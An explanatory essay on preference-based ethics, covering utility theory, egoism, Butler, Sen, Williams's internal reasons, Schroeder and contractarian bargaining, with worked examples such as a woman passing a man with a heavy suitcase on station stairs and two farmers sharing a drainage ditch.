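# Preference-based ethics, other people's welfare, and AI systems that learn values from preferences

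## What preferences are and what they have been asked to explain

In a preference-based ethics, what matters, or what anyone has reason to do, depends only on what individuals want. Economists, decision theorists and many moral philosophers use such theories, and some engineers now build AI systems that learn their goals from people's choices. Much of the theories' appeal lies in respect for people's own judgement about their lives. It is less clear what they imply about other people's lives. Suppose a man at the bottom of a station staircase wants help carrying a heavy suitcase up. Maya is going up anyway and has a free hand. She will never see him again, nobody is watching, and she does not care whether he manages. Does his wanting help give Maya any reason to help him?

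The American philosopher William James thought that any creature's demand ought to be satisfied unless it conflicted with another creature's demand. *Preferences* (Fehige and Wessels 1998), a collection of essays, prints his remark as a motto next to an opposing one from John Rawls, that even intense wants are not by themselves reasons in matters of justice. James was writing about what ought to happen, so a reader can agree with him that the suitcase ought to reach the top of the stairs and still ask why Maya, who has no desire for it to get there, has a reason to carry it.

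### Preferences and utility functions

In everyday speech, a preference is often just a liking, as when someone prefers tea to coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) describes a stricter philosophical notion, in which a preference is a subjective comparative evaluation. It is comparative because it ranks one thing against another, whereas a wish has only one object. It is subjective because it belongs to somebody, unlike a claim that one thing is simply better than another. Here, the things ranked are possible states of affairs, and the ranking takes into account everything the person cares about. Someone who likes the taste of coffee better may still prefer, all things considered, to drink tea because coffee would keep them awake.

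Under this definition, people can have preferences about things beyond their own lives. They may prefer that a friend's child recover, that a rival fail, or that a forest outlast them. An other-regarding preference is a preference about how someone else fares, held for its own sake. It may be kind or hostile. A hostile one, that someone else fare badly, is called an antisocial preference. If Maya helped with the suitcase because her employer was watching, her preference would not be other-regarding, since she would want the suitcase upstairs only as a means to something else.

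A utility function represents a person's ranking of states of affairs by giving each state A a number u(A), so that u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. The ranking must be complete (for any two states, the person prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). The numbers represent only the order of the states, so 3, 2, 1 represents a ranking of three states as well as 100, 2, 1 does.

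Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to measure how far apart the states lie from the way people rank gambles. For example, Maya prefers a free evening to a work dinner, and the work dinner to a night stuck at the station. We can assign 1 to the free evening and 0 to the night at the station. She then chooses between the dinner for certain and a lottery that gives her the free evening with probability p and the night at the station otherwise. She takes the dinner when p is low and the lottery when p is high. If she is indifferent at p = 0.7, the dinner gets the number 0.7.

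Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this works in general, provided the person's preferences among lotteries meet a few conditions. The preferences must be complete and transitive, there must always be some probability at which the person is indifferent, as Maya is at 0.7, and mixing two lotteries with the same third possibility must not reverse their order. A person whose preferences meet these conditions always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Only the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978) that such conditions are inescapable criteria of rationality for policy decisions, but Fehige and Wessels regard practically all of the axioms in this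 field as open to doubt.

Utility in this sense represents what a person prefers, whatever that is, rather than an amount of pleasure or benefit, so a saint and a miser can both maximise it. Economists once used the word to mean pleasure, until Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure and that economists should make do with rankings. The numbers also cannot be compared between people. If Maya's scale runs from 0 to 1 and the man's from 0 to 100, the difference reflects a choice of units and does not show which of them cares more. Fehige and Wessels imagine a single coconut that could go either to John or to Jim. Deciding who would get more out of it requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's preference is stronger, or one person's gain larger, than another's, and the lottery method does not provide one.

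### Revealed, stated and idealised preferences

A revealed preference is one that an observer attributes to a person based on their choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. A stated preference is one that the person reports when asked. An idealised preference is one that the person would have if they were fully informed and reasoned without error. The philosopher Richard Arneson's version also requires a calm mood and thorough deliberation.

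The three can conflict. After a flood, Tom has £50 that he could give to the town's relief fund, give to a village up the valley, or keep. He tells a pollster that he would most like to give it to the town, but he keeps it. If he knew that the town fund already had more than it could spend while the village had received nothing, he would, on reflection, want the village to have it.

A choice is evidence of a preference only in combination with what the chooser believes. Tom's inaction may show that he wanted to keep the money, despite what he told the pollster. But he may also have believed that the fund had closed, in which case keeping the money reveals very little about how he ranks keeping it against giving it. People also have preferences about matters on which they will never have a choice, such as which lottery ticket wins. The idealised preference corrects for Tom's mistake about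 the fund, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, there seems to be no easy way to work out someone's ideal preferences from their actual preferences and circumstances.

Choices that people make out of regard for others are particularly easy to misread. The same entry gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who can take the last apple in the fruit basket or go without dessert. Out of politeness, she goes without. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. An observer who records only which objects she takes will conclude that she prefers nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing. Erna's preferences are consistent, though, because she wants to avoid taking the last piece. Every method that economists and computer scientists have developed for inferring preferences from behaviour relies on some assumption about how the chooser understands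 the options.

### Three claims about preferences

Philosophers have used preferences to explain at least three things: welfare, reasons for action, and moral rightness. On the first view, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. On the second, called the desire-based theory of reasons, a person has a reason to act only if acting serves something she wants or would want on reflection. Opponents of this theory believe in objective reasons, which a person has regardless of what she wants or would want on reflection. On the third view, an act is right or wrong because of how well it satisfies the preferences of the people it affects.

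Fehige and Wessels favour a package of such claims, which they call preferentialism. On this view, people are rational if they do what they expect will best satisfy their own preferences, and moral if they do what will best satisfy everybody's. In their example, Popeye likes spinach and none of his other wishes conflicts with eating it, so he has a reason to get some. Mary dislikes spinach and has no further aim that eating it would serve, so she has no reason to eat it, and a theory of rationality that required her to eat it anyway would be "dictatorial". Morally, because Popeye likes spinach, the world would be a little better if other people gave him some, so they ought to.

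In this example, Popeye's liking for spinach gives him a reason to get it and gives other people an obligation to hand it over. By the standard that applied to Mary, whether it also gives them a reason to do so depends on what they want. Maya is like someone who could pass the spinach and cannot be bothered. The desire-based theory makes no exception for cases that affect other people, so anyone who doubts that Mary's standard also applies to Maya needs an argument. The doubt arises because nobody else goes without anything when Mary leaves her spinach, whereas the man at the station is left with his suitcase.

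The theory has another unwelcome implication. Fehige and Wessels consider a person who consistently and with full understanding wants to eat mud, and another who wants to exterminate a racial minority. They suggest that a preferentialist should stop calling the mud-eater irrational, and may have to stop calling the would-be murderer irrational too. In that case, morality can require what a person has no reason to do, because the minority ought to flourish but the would-be murderer has no reason to let it.

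Each of the three claims can be held without the others. A judge might think that people's lives go well when they get what they want, but also that he has a reason to punish the guilty whatever he or anyone else wants, and that punishment is right even if it helps nobody, as Immanuel Kant believed. A widow might believe that only pleasure makes a life go well and that morality is a set of fixed rules, but that her reason to finish her late husband's garden is simply that she wants to. She might add that she would have no reason to finish it, or to obey the moral rules, if doing so served nothing she wanted. A legislator might think that the right policy is the one that best satisfies the citizens' preferences, but doubt that getting what they want always makes people better off, and insist that everyone has a reason to support the policy, including those who do not care about their fellow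 citizens.

### What people want and how well their lives go

*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) defends the claim about welfare against objective list theories, which hold that goods such as health, education and friendship make a life better whether or not the person wants them. Critics of the claim include the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman, who objects in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* to any attempt to define welfare in terms of preferences.

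Two tables help show what is at issue. Both have a row for each person and a column for each way the world might be. The first shows how highly each person ranks each world, and the second shows how well each person's life goes in it. Ben, for example, wants his sister not to suffer. She lives far away, they have lost touch, and he will never hear how she is. The numbers below are invented and can be compared only within a row.

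| | Sister suffers | Sister does not suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Preference table: Ben | 0 | 1 |
| Preference table: sister | 0 | 1 |
| Welfare table: Ben | 6 | 6 |
| Welfare table: sister | 2 | 7 |

His sister's suffering is bad from Ben's point of view, but most people would say it is not bad *for* him, since he does not feel it or know of it and his days are the same either way. Ben's two rows would be sure to match only if he were entirely selfish. To fill in the preference table, we have to find out what people want, or would want on reflection, but the welfare table requires a view about what makes a life good for the person living it.

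Someone who wants to help Ben will act differently depending on whether she goes by his welfare or his preferences. Suppose she can either send him on a pleasant holiday or secretly pay for his sister's treatment. If she goes by his welfare, she will choose the holiday. But Ben would want her to pay for the treatment, and more information would not change his mind, so by choosing the holiday she overrules him for his own good. She can avoid this by defining welfare as the satisfaction of preferences. The treatment then benefits Ben, but so does every remote event he wants. If he were a crueller man, that could include the misery of someone he will never meet.

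Economists face a version of the same problem. People's choices reflect their own interests, but also their concern for others, their ideas about justice and their loyalty to traditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences concludes that no single notion of preference can be closely connected to both choice and welfare. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, responds that the word has two senses, one closely connected to choice and the other to welfare. It is simpler to use "preference" for the overall ranking and "welfare" for how well a life goes for the one living it, and to treat any link between them as a claim that needs support.

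### Egoism, utilitarianism and the step between them

Separating the tables makes it easier to see how two well-known theories differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Egoism* (2002) defines rational egoism as the view that a person ought to do something if and only if, and because, it maximises her own self-interest, where the "ought" is not restricted to morality. Psychological egoism is the descriptive view that each person's only ultimate aim is her own welfare. Under rational egoism, what a person ought to do depends only on her own row of the welfare table. So however much Ben wants his sister to be well, he has most reason to help her only if nothing else he could do would make his own life go better.

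Preference utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, counted equally. On this view, Maya ought to carry the man's suitcase in the station case, provided that his wish for help is stronger than her wish to walk on without it.

To reach that verdict, the utilitarian has to assume that the man's preference counts in its own right in deciding what Maya should do, independently of what she wants or what would be good for her. If the verdict is also supposed to give Maya a reason to help, a rational egoist denies this assumption. An egoist can agree that the man wants help, and even that his wish is stronger than Maya's, and still ask why that gives her a reason to help him. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick found both egoism and universal benevolence reasonable and could not reconcile them. A desire-based theory of reasons does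 not settle the matter in the utilitarian's favour either, because it would give Maya a reason to help if she cared about the man or needed something from him, and she does neither.

Fehige and Wessels describe three responses to a case where someone seems to have an obligation but no reason to meet it. We can conclude that there was no obligation, conclude that the theory of reasons was mistaken, or leave the obligation "dangling" and accept that some people have duties they have no reason to fulfil. Fehige and Wessels also warn against rejecting an argument for morality just because it fails for one person, since it may work for others. We should therefore ask whether any attempt to supply the missing reason works at all, and for whom.

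The question is whether an ethics that starts from what individuals want can give someone like Maya a reason to weigh other people's welfare. The reason might come from her need for other people's cooperation, from consistency among her own judgements, from a fair way of adding up what everyone wants, or from what she would want if she knew more and reasoned better. Or the man's need might give her a reason that doesn't depend on her preferences at all.

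## Whether reasons based on preferences must be selfish

A desire-based theory gives Maya no reason to carry the suitcase, because she does not care whether it gets to the top of the stairs. Some people suspect that the theory has a worse flaw. If all of a person's reasons come from her own preferences, it can seem that even the kindest person helps others only for her own sake. The argument goes like this:

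1. A person has a reason to do something only if doing it satisfies one of her own preferences.
2. Whoever acts to satisfy her own preferences is seeking her own satisfaction.
3. Whoever seeks her own satisfaction is acting out of self-interest.
4. So every reason a person has is a reason of self-interest.

Premise 1 is a simple version of the desire-based theory, so anyone who holds the theory but rejects the conclusion must reject premise 2 or premise 3. The argument goes wrong by using "satisfaction" in two senses. Satisfying a preference means making the world the way someone wants it, while satisfying a person means making her feel content. If Ben arranges treatment for his estranged sister and she recovers but he never hears about it, he gets what he wanted and feels no different. If "satisfaction" means only that the world is as the person wants it, premise 2 is true but premise 3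 is false, because Ben gains nothing for himself. If it means a feeling of contentment, premise 3 is more plausible but premise 2 is false, because Ben is not seeking a feeling.

The Anglican clergyman Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), traced arguments of this kind to a confusion between whose desire it is and what the desire is for. He accepted that love of a neighbour belongs to the person who feels it just as much as self-love does. But by self-love he meant a general desire for one's own happiness, as distinct from desires for particular things outside oneself, such as food, honour, a friend's safety or an enemy's ruin. If we call all of these self-love because they belong to the person who has them, no creature could act from anything else. We would need new words to distinguish a man who coolly works out what will profit him from one who ruins himself to save his friend.

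Even if the man who ruins himself must expect to enjoy his friend's safety, as an egoist might reply, that pleasure is no evidence of a selfish aim. Butler argued that such enjoyment depends on an earlier desire. Eating is more enjoyable than swallowing a stone because we have an appetite for food, and the friend's safety pleases the man because he already wanted it. This does not prove that he wanted it for its own sake, because people are also pleased to get things they want only as a means, such as a bus that comes on time. An egoist can still make the psychological claim that all apparently unselfish desires derive from selfish ones. That claim needs evidence about how people behave, such as economists' experiments on giving, and does not follow from the fact that people's preferences are their own.

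Unselfish desires can be unkind. Butler thought that hatred of a neighbour was as disinterested as love, because people will ruin themselves to destroy an enemy as well as to save a friend. According to rational egoism, a vindictive man should stop, because his revenge is bad for him, but on a desire-based theory he has a reason to carry on if he wants revenge more than his own happiness.

Butler also argued that people who care only about their own happiness are likely to miss it. Happiness comes from getting particular things we want, so someone who wanted only happiness would have nothing to enjoy. He added that a benevolent person enjoys success as much as an ambitious one does and copes better with failure, because having tried to do good brings some satisfaction. If he was right, Maya may have a selfish reason to become someone who cares about strangers. But she might do just as well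 by taking up music, and until she cares about strangers, the argument gives her no reason to pick up the suitcase.

### Sympathy and commitment

A preference ranking can hide important differences even among people who help others. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen criticised the assumption that people always pursue their own interests, which the Victorian economist Francis Edgeworth had called the first principle of economics. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), Sen thought a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare may be only one.

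Sen distinguished two ways concern for others can affect choice. In sympathy, another person's welfare affects one's own. His example is someone who is made sick by knowing that others are being tortured. In commitment, a person acts for others even though she expects that another option would leave her better off. Someone acts from commitment if she could put the torture out of her mind but gives up her holidays to campaign against it because she thinks it is wrong.

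Suppose an old man's cellar floods and three neighbours each give up a Saturday to help him bail it out. Ada expects him to pay her. Bill can't enjoy his day off while he knows the old man is up to his knees in water. Cora could enjoy hers, and knows she would have a nicer time at home, but she thinks neighbours should help each other. The numbers are again invented and comparable only within a row.

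| | Welfare if at home | Welfare if helping | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (payment) | 5 | 7 | Helping |
| Bill (sympathy) | 3 | 6 | Helping |
| Cora (commitment) | 6 | 4 | Helping |

All three rank helping above staying at home, so an economist who recorded only their rankings could not tell them apart. If the economist also assumed that people rank highest whatever is best for them, he would conclude that Cora benefits from her day in the cellar. Sen complained that economists give a person one ordering and expect it to represent her interests, her welfare, her idea of what ought to be done and her actual choices. He wrote that a person who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

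Cora does prefer, all things considered, to help, so Sen's complaint does not show that people lack an overall ranking. But her ranking cannot show why she prefers this, and the reason matters when circumstances change. Ada would go home if the old man ran out of money, and Bill would have had a pleasant Saturday if nobody had told him about the flood.

Sen called behaviour based on sympathy "in an important sense egoistic", because a sympathetic person gains from other people's pleasure and suffers from their pain. By Butler's standard, that is not enough to make the behaviour egoistic. Suppose Bill is bailing out an old man's flooded cellar. He will feel better once it is dry, but that may not be why he is helping. Peacock (2019) points out in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that a person can expect to benefit from helping without having that benefit as her goal. We could test Bill's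 goal by offering him a pill that would make him forget the flood. If he only wanted to stop feeling bad, he would be as happy to take the pill as to help, but if he wanted the cellar to be dry, the pill would be useless to him.

Peacock also notes that sympathy in Sen's sense need not lead to any action. If the fire brigade pumped out the cellar, Bill would be just as relieved. On Peacock's reading, commitment differs from sympathy in the reason a person acts, rather than in how much welfare she expects. So Cora could still be acting from commitment if she learned that there would be cake and that she would enjoy the day after all.

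It is less clear whether Cora is acting on a preference. She might say that she is helping because neighbours should, and that what she wants is irrelevant. A desire-based theorist would reply that anyone who acts on a principle must care about it, and that caring about it is enough to give her a reason. This reply works for Cora, but it doesn't show that someone who cares about neither the old man nor the principle has a reason to help.

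### Williams's argument for internal reasons

In *Internal and external reasons* (1981), the English philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished two readings of the claim that a person has a reason to do something. On the internal reading, the claim is true only if the action would serve some motive she has. On the external reading, it can be true whatever her motives are, so objective reasons would have to be external. Williams argued that someone has no reason to help others if helping would serve nothing she cares about and she could not come to care about helping by reasoning from what she does care about.

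On the internal reading, a person has reason to do what she would be motivated to do after deliberating soundly from the motives she already has, which may differ from what she wants at the moment. Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. The man thinks he has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, but he doesn't. People can also have reasons they don't know about, because they are missing a relevant fact. For Williams, a person's motives include loyalties, emotional reactions, long-term projects and dispositions to approve or disapprove, as well as ordinary desires, and they need not be selfish.

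Sound deliberation that starts from a person's preferences can correct false beliefs, find the cheapest or most pleasant means to an end, and fit two aims together by doing one before the other. It can settle which of two conflicting aims matters more to the person. It can also make a vague aim specific, as when someone who wants an entertaining evening works out what would be entertaining. Deliberation can involve imagination too. Someone who pictures in detail what it would be like to get what she wants may stop wanting it, or may find that she wants something new.

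Maya might try this at the station. If she pictured the man dragging his suitcase up forty steps with a bad back, and remembered doing the same herself, she might find that she wanted to help. In that case she had a reason to help all along, even though she did not know it. But she might picture all of this accurately and still not care. The argument that she would then have no reason at all can be set out in six steps:

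1. If something is a reason for a person to act, she could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain her action.
2. Only something that motivates a person can explain what she does intentionally.
3. An external reason could exist without motivating her, so its existence alone could not explain her action. Her belief that she had the reason might explain it.
4. If she did not care before, coming to believe this must give her a new motivation. For the belief to be more than the result of pressure or rhetoric, she must reach it by deliberating correctly.
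5. Correct deliberation has to start from motivations that she already has.
6. So if deliberation can lead her from her existing motivations to the new one, she already had an internal reason. If it cannot, she has no reason.

Williams took an example from Henry James's story about Owen Wingrave. Owen hates everything about military life, but his family insists that he should join the army because his male ancestors did. They might say that he has a reason to join, and they would not withdraw the claim if they learned that nothing he cares about could lead him to do so. Moving speeches might change his mind, but that would not show that he had a reason before he heard them. To many readers, the relatives seem to be passing off what they want as something that Owen has overlooked.

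Premise 5 is the weakest point in the argument. Someone who sees smoke can conclude that there is a fire without first wanting to believe it. An opponent of Williams could say that Maya might, in the same way, correctly reason that the man's difficulty counts in favour of helping him. Williams thought his opponents had to explain why this would be reasoning rather than conversion. He admitted that there is no sharp line between the two, and concluded that it is sometimes indeterminate whether a person has a reason.

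Much therefore depends on what counts as deliberating correctly. If it requires only true beliefs, consistency and a vivid imagination, a person could presumably do it perfectly and remain indifferent to strangers. If it also requires giving some weight to other people's needs, nobody who deliberated correctly could remain indifferent, but the theory would then contain the principle it was meant to do without. *Beyond Objectivism and Subjectivism*, a reply to Derek Parfit's objections to desire-based theories, agrees that these theories would no longer be distinct from their rivals if desire-based theorists relied on substantive principles of this kind.

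The same paper defends a mixed view, on which some reasons come from desires and others do not. Someone who wants to run a marathon for its own sake has a reason to run it that other people lack. But everyone has a reason to help people in need, including those who would not want to help even if they were well informed and reasoned without error. The paper's argument for this second claim is that helping people in need is good. Williams could agree that it would be good if Maya helped and still ask how that gives her a reason to do so.

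### The coherent torturer and the indifferent passer-by

The theory's implications are clearest for people who have no kind desires that deliberation could build on. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, who shares the Roman emperor's cruelty but makes no mistakes. Suppose that he wants above all to make other people suffer. He wants to cause them pain because he knows what it is like, and none of his other aims gives him a reason to stop. On Williams's theory, he has a reason to torture people. Sharon Street, who holds that a person's reasons depend on the values he or she happens to start from, accepts that such a Caligula is possible and that he would have conclusive reason to torture people for fun. She thinks that if people mostly have similar reasons, this is because they share a human nature.

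Suppose an indifferent woman walks past a pond where a child is drowning. She could save the child without giving anything up, but nothing she cares about would lead her to do so, however well she deliberated. On this theory, she has no reason to save the child. But unlike Caligula, who has a reason to prevent a rescue, she has no reason to let the child drown. So if a rescue would serve anything she wanted, even slightly, she would have a reason to attempt one.

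People who hold the theory can still call Caligula cruel and the woman callous. They can say that what Caligula does is terrible for his victims and that the world would be much better if he stopped. They can also say that his victims have reason to fight him, and that anyone who cares about them has reason to lock him up. Williams added that people who care about others have reason to encourage the same concern in other people, including through how they bring up children. If morality is about what would best satisfy everyone's preferences, people who hold the theory can also call Caligula's conduct wrong.

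They cannot say that Caligula has a reason to stop, or that his victims' pain counts against torture in a way he has failed to notice. They also cannot call him irrational for not caring, or say that the indifferent woman ignored a reason to save the child. In Williams's view, the trouble with selfish people is not usually irrationality, and accusing them of it when nothing they care about supports the accusation is "bluff".

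Some believers in objective reasons would also decline to call Caligula irrational. They could say that he reasons faultlessly from what he cares about but fails to see a reason that he has, much as a colour-blind person can reason faultlessly and still fail to see that a berry is red. Williams's remark about bluff does not apply to this view. To reject it, he has to rely on his claim that a person can reach a new motive only by deliberating from old ones. The analogy with colour-blindness casts doubt on that claim but does not refute it.

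People disagree about how serious a problem this is for the theory. If blame makes sense only when a person had a reason to act differently, it is hard to see how we can blame Caligula. Manne (2011), in *Not by Reasons Alone*, defends the view that a person's reasons depend on their desires, but argues that ethics needs other concepts besides practical reason. If she is right, we can call Caligula cruel and his actions wrong without implying that he has a reason to stop.

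Such people may also be rare. Williams emphasised that we can seldom be confident that nothing in a person could lead her to care. When we tell a man who denies any interest in his health that he has a reason to take his medicine, we may suspect that at some level he wants to be well. Most people who seem indifferent to strangers may likewise care about them at some level. Some philosophers go further and hope that everyone's idealised preferences would converge. Without a guarantee that they would, whether a person has a reason to help depends on what that person is like.

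### Schroeder's reason for everyone

In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), the American philosopher Mark Schroeder tried to remove this dependence without giving up the desire-based theory. On his account, a fact is a reason for someone to act if it helps explain why the action would promote something she wants. An action promotes an outcome if it makes the outcome even slightly more likely than doing nothing would. The desire need not be a desire to help anyone.

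One fact can be a reason for people who want very different things. True beliefs, for example, help a burglar get into a house and a doctor cure a patient, so both have some reason to form them. Schroeder suggested that moral reasons might work the same way. If helping people in need promotes almost anything a person could want, then almost everyone has a reason to do it. That reason wouldn't depend on any particular desire, because if one were taken away, others would still support it.

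Suppose Maya wants a cup of coffee from the kiosk at the top of the stairs. If she helps the man, the stairs will clear a little sooner, so the kiosk is slightly less likely to shut before she gets there. Her chance of getting coffee might go up from 90% to 90.1%. On Schroeder's account, that increase is enough to make the man's need a reason for her to help.

It looks like a very weak reason. If we measured its strength by multiplying how much she wants the coffee by how much likelier the coffee becomes, a desire of strength 10 would give a reason of strength 0.01, and the slightest wish to keep her hand free would outweigh it. Schroeder rejected this measure. He held that a reason's weight depends on how much weight it is correct to give it in deliberation, which in turn depends on reasons that everyone who deliberates shares. A reason could then be weighty for Maya even if its connection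 to her desires was very weak.

But Schroeder still has to show that everyone who deliberates shares a reason to give strangers' needs a lot of weight, and on his theory that reason must also come from what people want. People can see why giving weight to evidence would help anyone get what they want, but it is much harder to see why giving weight to strangers' needs would, especially for someone powerful enough to do without other people's goodwill.

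The low standard for promotion also gives people many other reasons. Schroeder accepted that a person has a reason to eat her car, since it contains iron that she needs, but he thought the reason so weak that it would be misleading to mention it. By the same standard, Maya has a reason to leave the man where he is, because she would then have both hands free to find her purse. So even if she has some reason to help him, we can conclude very little about whether she should until we know how its weight compares with that of her reasons not to.

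Other critics object that this would be the wrong kind of reason, however strong it was. The man's difficulty ought to matter because of what it is like for him, and Maya's chances of getting coffee seem irrelevant. Schroeder could answer that the coffee is not her reason. When a driver brakes for a lorry, her reason is that the lorry is coming. Her desire to stay alive explains why this is a reason for her, but she need not think about that desire. In the same way, Maya's reason would be that the man needs help, and her desires would only explain why this is a reason for her.

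This is a good reply to the charge that she would be acting selfishly, since a person who thinks only about the man's need can be as unselfish as Butler's friend. But it does not explain why the importance of his need should depend on her desires. The ideally coherent Caligula shows the difficulty. If all he wants is to make people suffer, he has no other desire that could support helping them. An injured prisoner's need for a doctor may still give Caligula a reason to send for one, but only because a prisoner who recovers can be tortured for longer.

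## Caring for others as part of a bargain

Maya will never see the man with the suitcase again, so he can neither help nor harm her. But her neighbours, colleagues and landlord could all make her life easier or harder. Contractarianism is the theory that moral rules get their authority from an agreement that people have reason to make for their own benefit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, people have two motives for making such an agreement: they fear what others could do to them, and they can get more by working together than alone. People can have both motives without caring about anyone else.

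Thomas Hobbes gave social contract theory its first full defence in the seventeenth century, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Contract Theory*. He thought life without government would be so dangerous that people would do well to agree to give up the right to settle their own disputes. But anyone might break the agreement when it suited them, so Hobbes wanted a sovereign with the power to punish. This solution is risky because people desperate enough for peace have reason to accept a tyrant. The philosopher David Gauthier and the economist Ken Binmore both looked for a safer one. Gauthier argued that keeping agreements is rational in itself, and Binmore argued that people who meet often enough can police each other.

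### Cooperation between people who meet again

Suppose two farmers, Rosa and Karl, share a drainage ditch. Every spring, each can clear half of it or stay at home, and neither cares how the other fares. In the table, the first number in each pair is Rosa's utility and the second is Karl's.

| | Karl clears | Karl stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa clears | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Rosa stays at home | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

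If Karl clears his half, Rosa gets 5 by staying at home and only 3 by working. If he stays at home, she gets 1 by staying at home too and 0 by working. Karl faces the same payoffs, so each does better at home whatever the other does. They end up with 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both worked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Gauthier's *Morals by agreement* (1986) starts from situations like it, in which everyone does worse because each person directly pursues her own utility.

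Appeals to kindness cannot solve the problem, because the numbers already include everything Rosa and Karl care about. If Karl cared enough about Rosa's fields, he would no longer get 5 from leaving her to do the work, and they would be playing a different game. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, concludes that rational players do not cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma they play only once. He adds that humans could not have become social animals if life were like that.

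Rosa and Karl, however, will probably face the same choice next spring. Let δ be the chance, after each spring, that there will be another one. Each farmer could follow what game theorists call the grim strategy, which is to clear the ditch until the other fails to, and then never clear it again. If Karl follows it, Rosa can compare what she expects from working every year with what she expects from cheating now:

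- working: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- cheating: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Working is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or when δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Cheating gains her 2 this spring and loses her 2 in every later one, so it has no advantage once she can expect at least one more spring. If δ is 0.9, she expects 30 from working and 14 from cheating. If δ is 0.2, because Karl is about to sell his farm, she expects 3.75 from working and 5.25 from cheating, so she should cheat. The calculation is the same if the farmers are sure to meet again but care less about the future. In that case, δ is the weight they give to next year relative to this one.

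The arrangement works only if Rosa and Karl don't know when it will end. If both knew that a certain spring was the last, neither would have a reason to work then, so neither could punish cheating the year before, and the same reasoning would rule out cooperation in every earlier year. *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains that this argument fails when there is no last period. Rosa must also be able to find out what Karl did. Binmore gives the example of diamond traders in Antwerp, who hand each other stones without written contracts because traders suspected of cheating are shut out of the market. Punishments among people who know each other are usually milder, such as a gruffer greeting.

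This gives selfish people a reason to keep to an arrangement, but the arrangement may be unfair. Rosa might clear her half every year while Karl clears his only every other year. She would then average 1.5 and he would average 4. If she is patient enough, she has a reason to put up with this, because she would get only 1 if cooperation collapsed. The folk theorem, which game theorists proved in the 1950s, shows that almost any outcome can be stable in this way if it leaves each player better off than the worst the other could do to them. The farmers therefore have a great many possible agreements, and their interests conflict over which one to choose.

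### How bargainers divide the gains

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out what agreement two rational bargainers would reach. Suppose they have 10 units to divide, and each person's utility rises by the same amount with every unit she gets. If they fail to agree, each gets her fallback, whatever she can secure alone. Nash's solution is the split that maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks.

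| First person's fallback | Second person's fallback | Left to bargain over | Nash split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 and 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 7 and 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 and 0 |

In the middle row, a 7–3 split gives each person a gain of 3, so the product is 9. An equal split would give gains of 1 and 5, for a product of 5. The 7–3 split gives each person her fallback plus half of what remains. In the last row, the first person can take everything, so she gains nothing from an agreement and has no reason to offer the second person anything.

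In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006), Binmore treats Nash's solution as a prediction of what people would get by using whatever bargaining power they have. Others use it as a rule for fair compromise. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to choose between health proposals that would benefit three equally large groups by different amounts. One proposal might save the groups $1, $101 and $101 on a medical visit, and another $51 each. The first has the larger sum, but the second has the larger product. When the proposal with the larger sum was not the one with the larger product, people strongly preferred the larger product. This suggests that they dislike leaving one group with almost nothing. Every group in the study had the same fallback, so the result is not evidence that people think groups with more bargaining power should get more.

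Gauthier proposed instead that the largest concession anyone makes should be as small as possible. He measured each concession as a share of the most that person could have gained. If the fallbacks are 4 and 0, each person could gain at most 6, and in a 7–3 split each concedes half of that. Any other split would make someone concede more, so in this simple case his rule gives the same answer as Nash's.

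Gauthier also restricted where the fallbacks could come from. He adapted a condition from John Locke, that nobody may better himself by making others worse off. If the first person seized her 4 units from the second, her fallback returns to 0 and they split the 10 units equally, but if she grew the 4 units herself, she keeps her advantage. Gauthier defended this condition on practical grounds, although it looks like a moral rule brought in before any agreement. He argued that people will not reliably keep a bargain that others forced on them. This gives the strong a reason to bargain fairly with anyone whose resentment could harm them, but not with people too weak to make trouble.

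### Keeping an agreement when cheating would pay

Repetition does not help when one party can cheat secretly, or will never meet the other again. Gauthier tried to cover these cases too by contrasting people who always do what is best for themselves with people who keep their agreements so long as they expect the other party to do the same. If others can tell which kind of person someone is, they will make agreements only with the second kind. The second kind therefore does better, and Gauthier concluded that it is rational to act as such a person would, even when one would gain more by cheating.

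The argument depends on how easily people can detect a cheat. Suppose half the people in a town are reliable and half are cheats, and they meet in pairs for one-off ventures with the same payoffs as in the ditch example. When two reliable people meet, they recognise each other nine times out of ten, and then each gets 3. A reliable person who mistakes a cheat for reliable gets 0, and the cheat gets 5. In every other case, both get 1.

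| How often cheats pass as reliable | Reliable person's average | Cheat's average |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 2.2 |

With these numbers, people do better by being reliable only if cheats pass as reliable less than 36% of the time. Gauthier claimed only that people are translucent, not transparent, meaning that others can partly detect their intentions.

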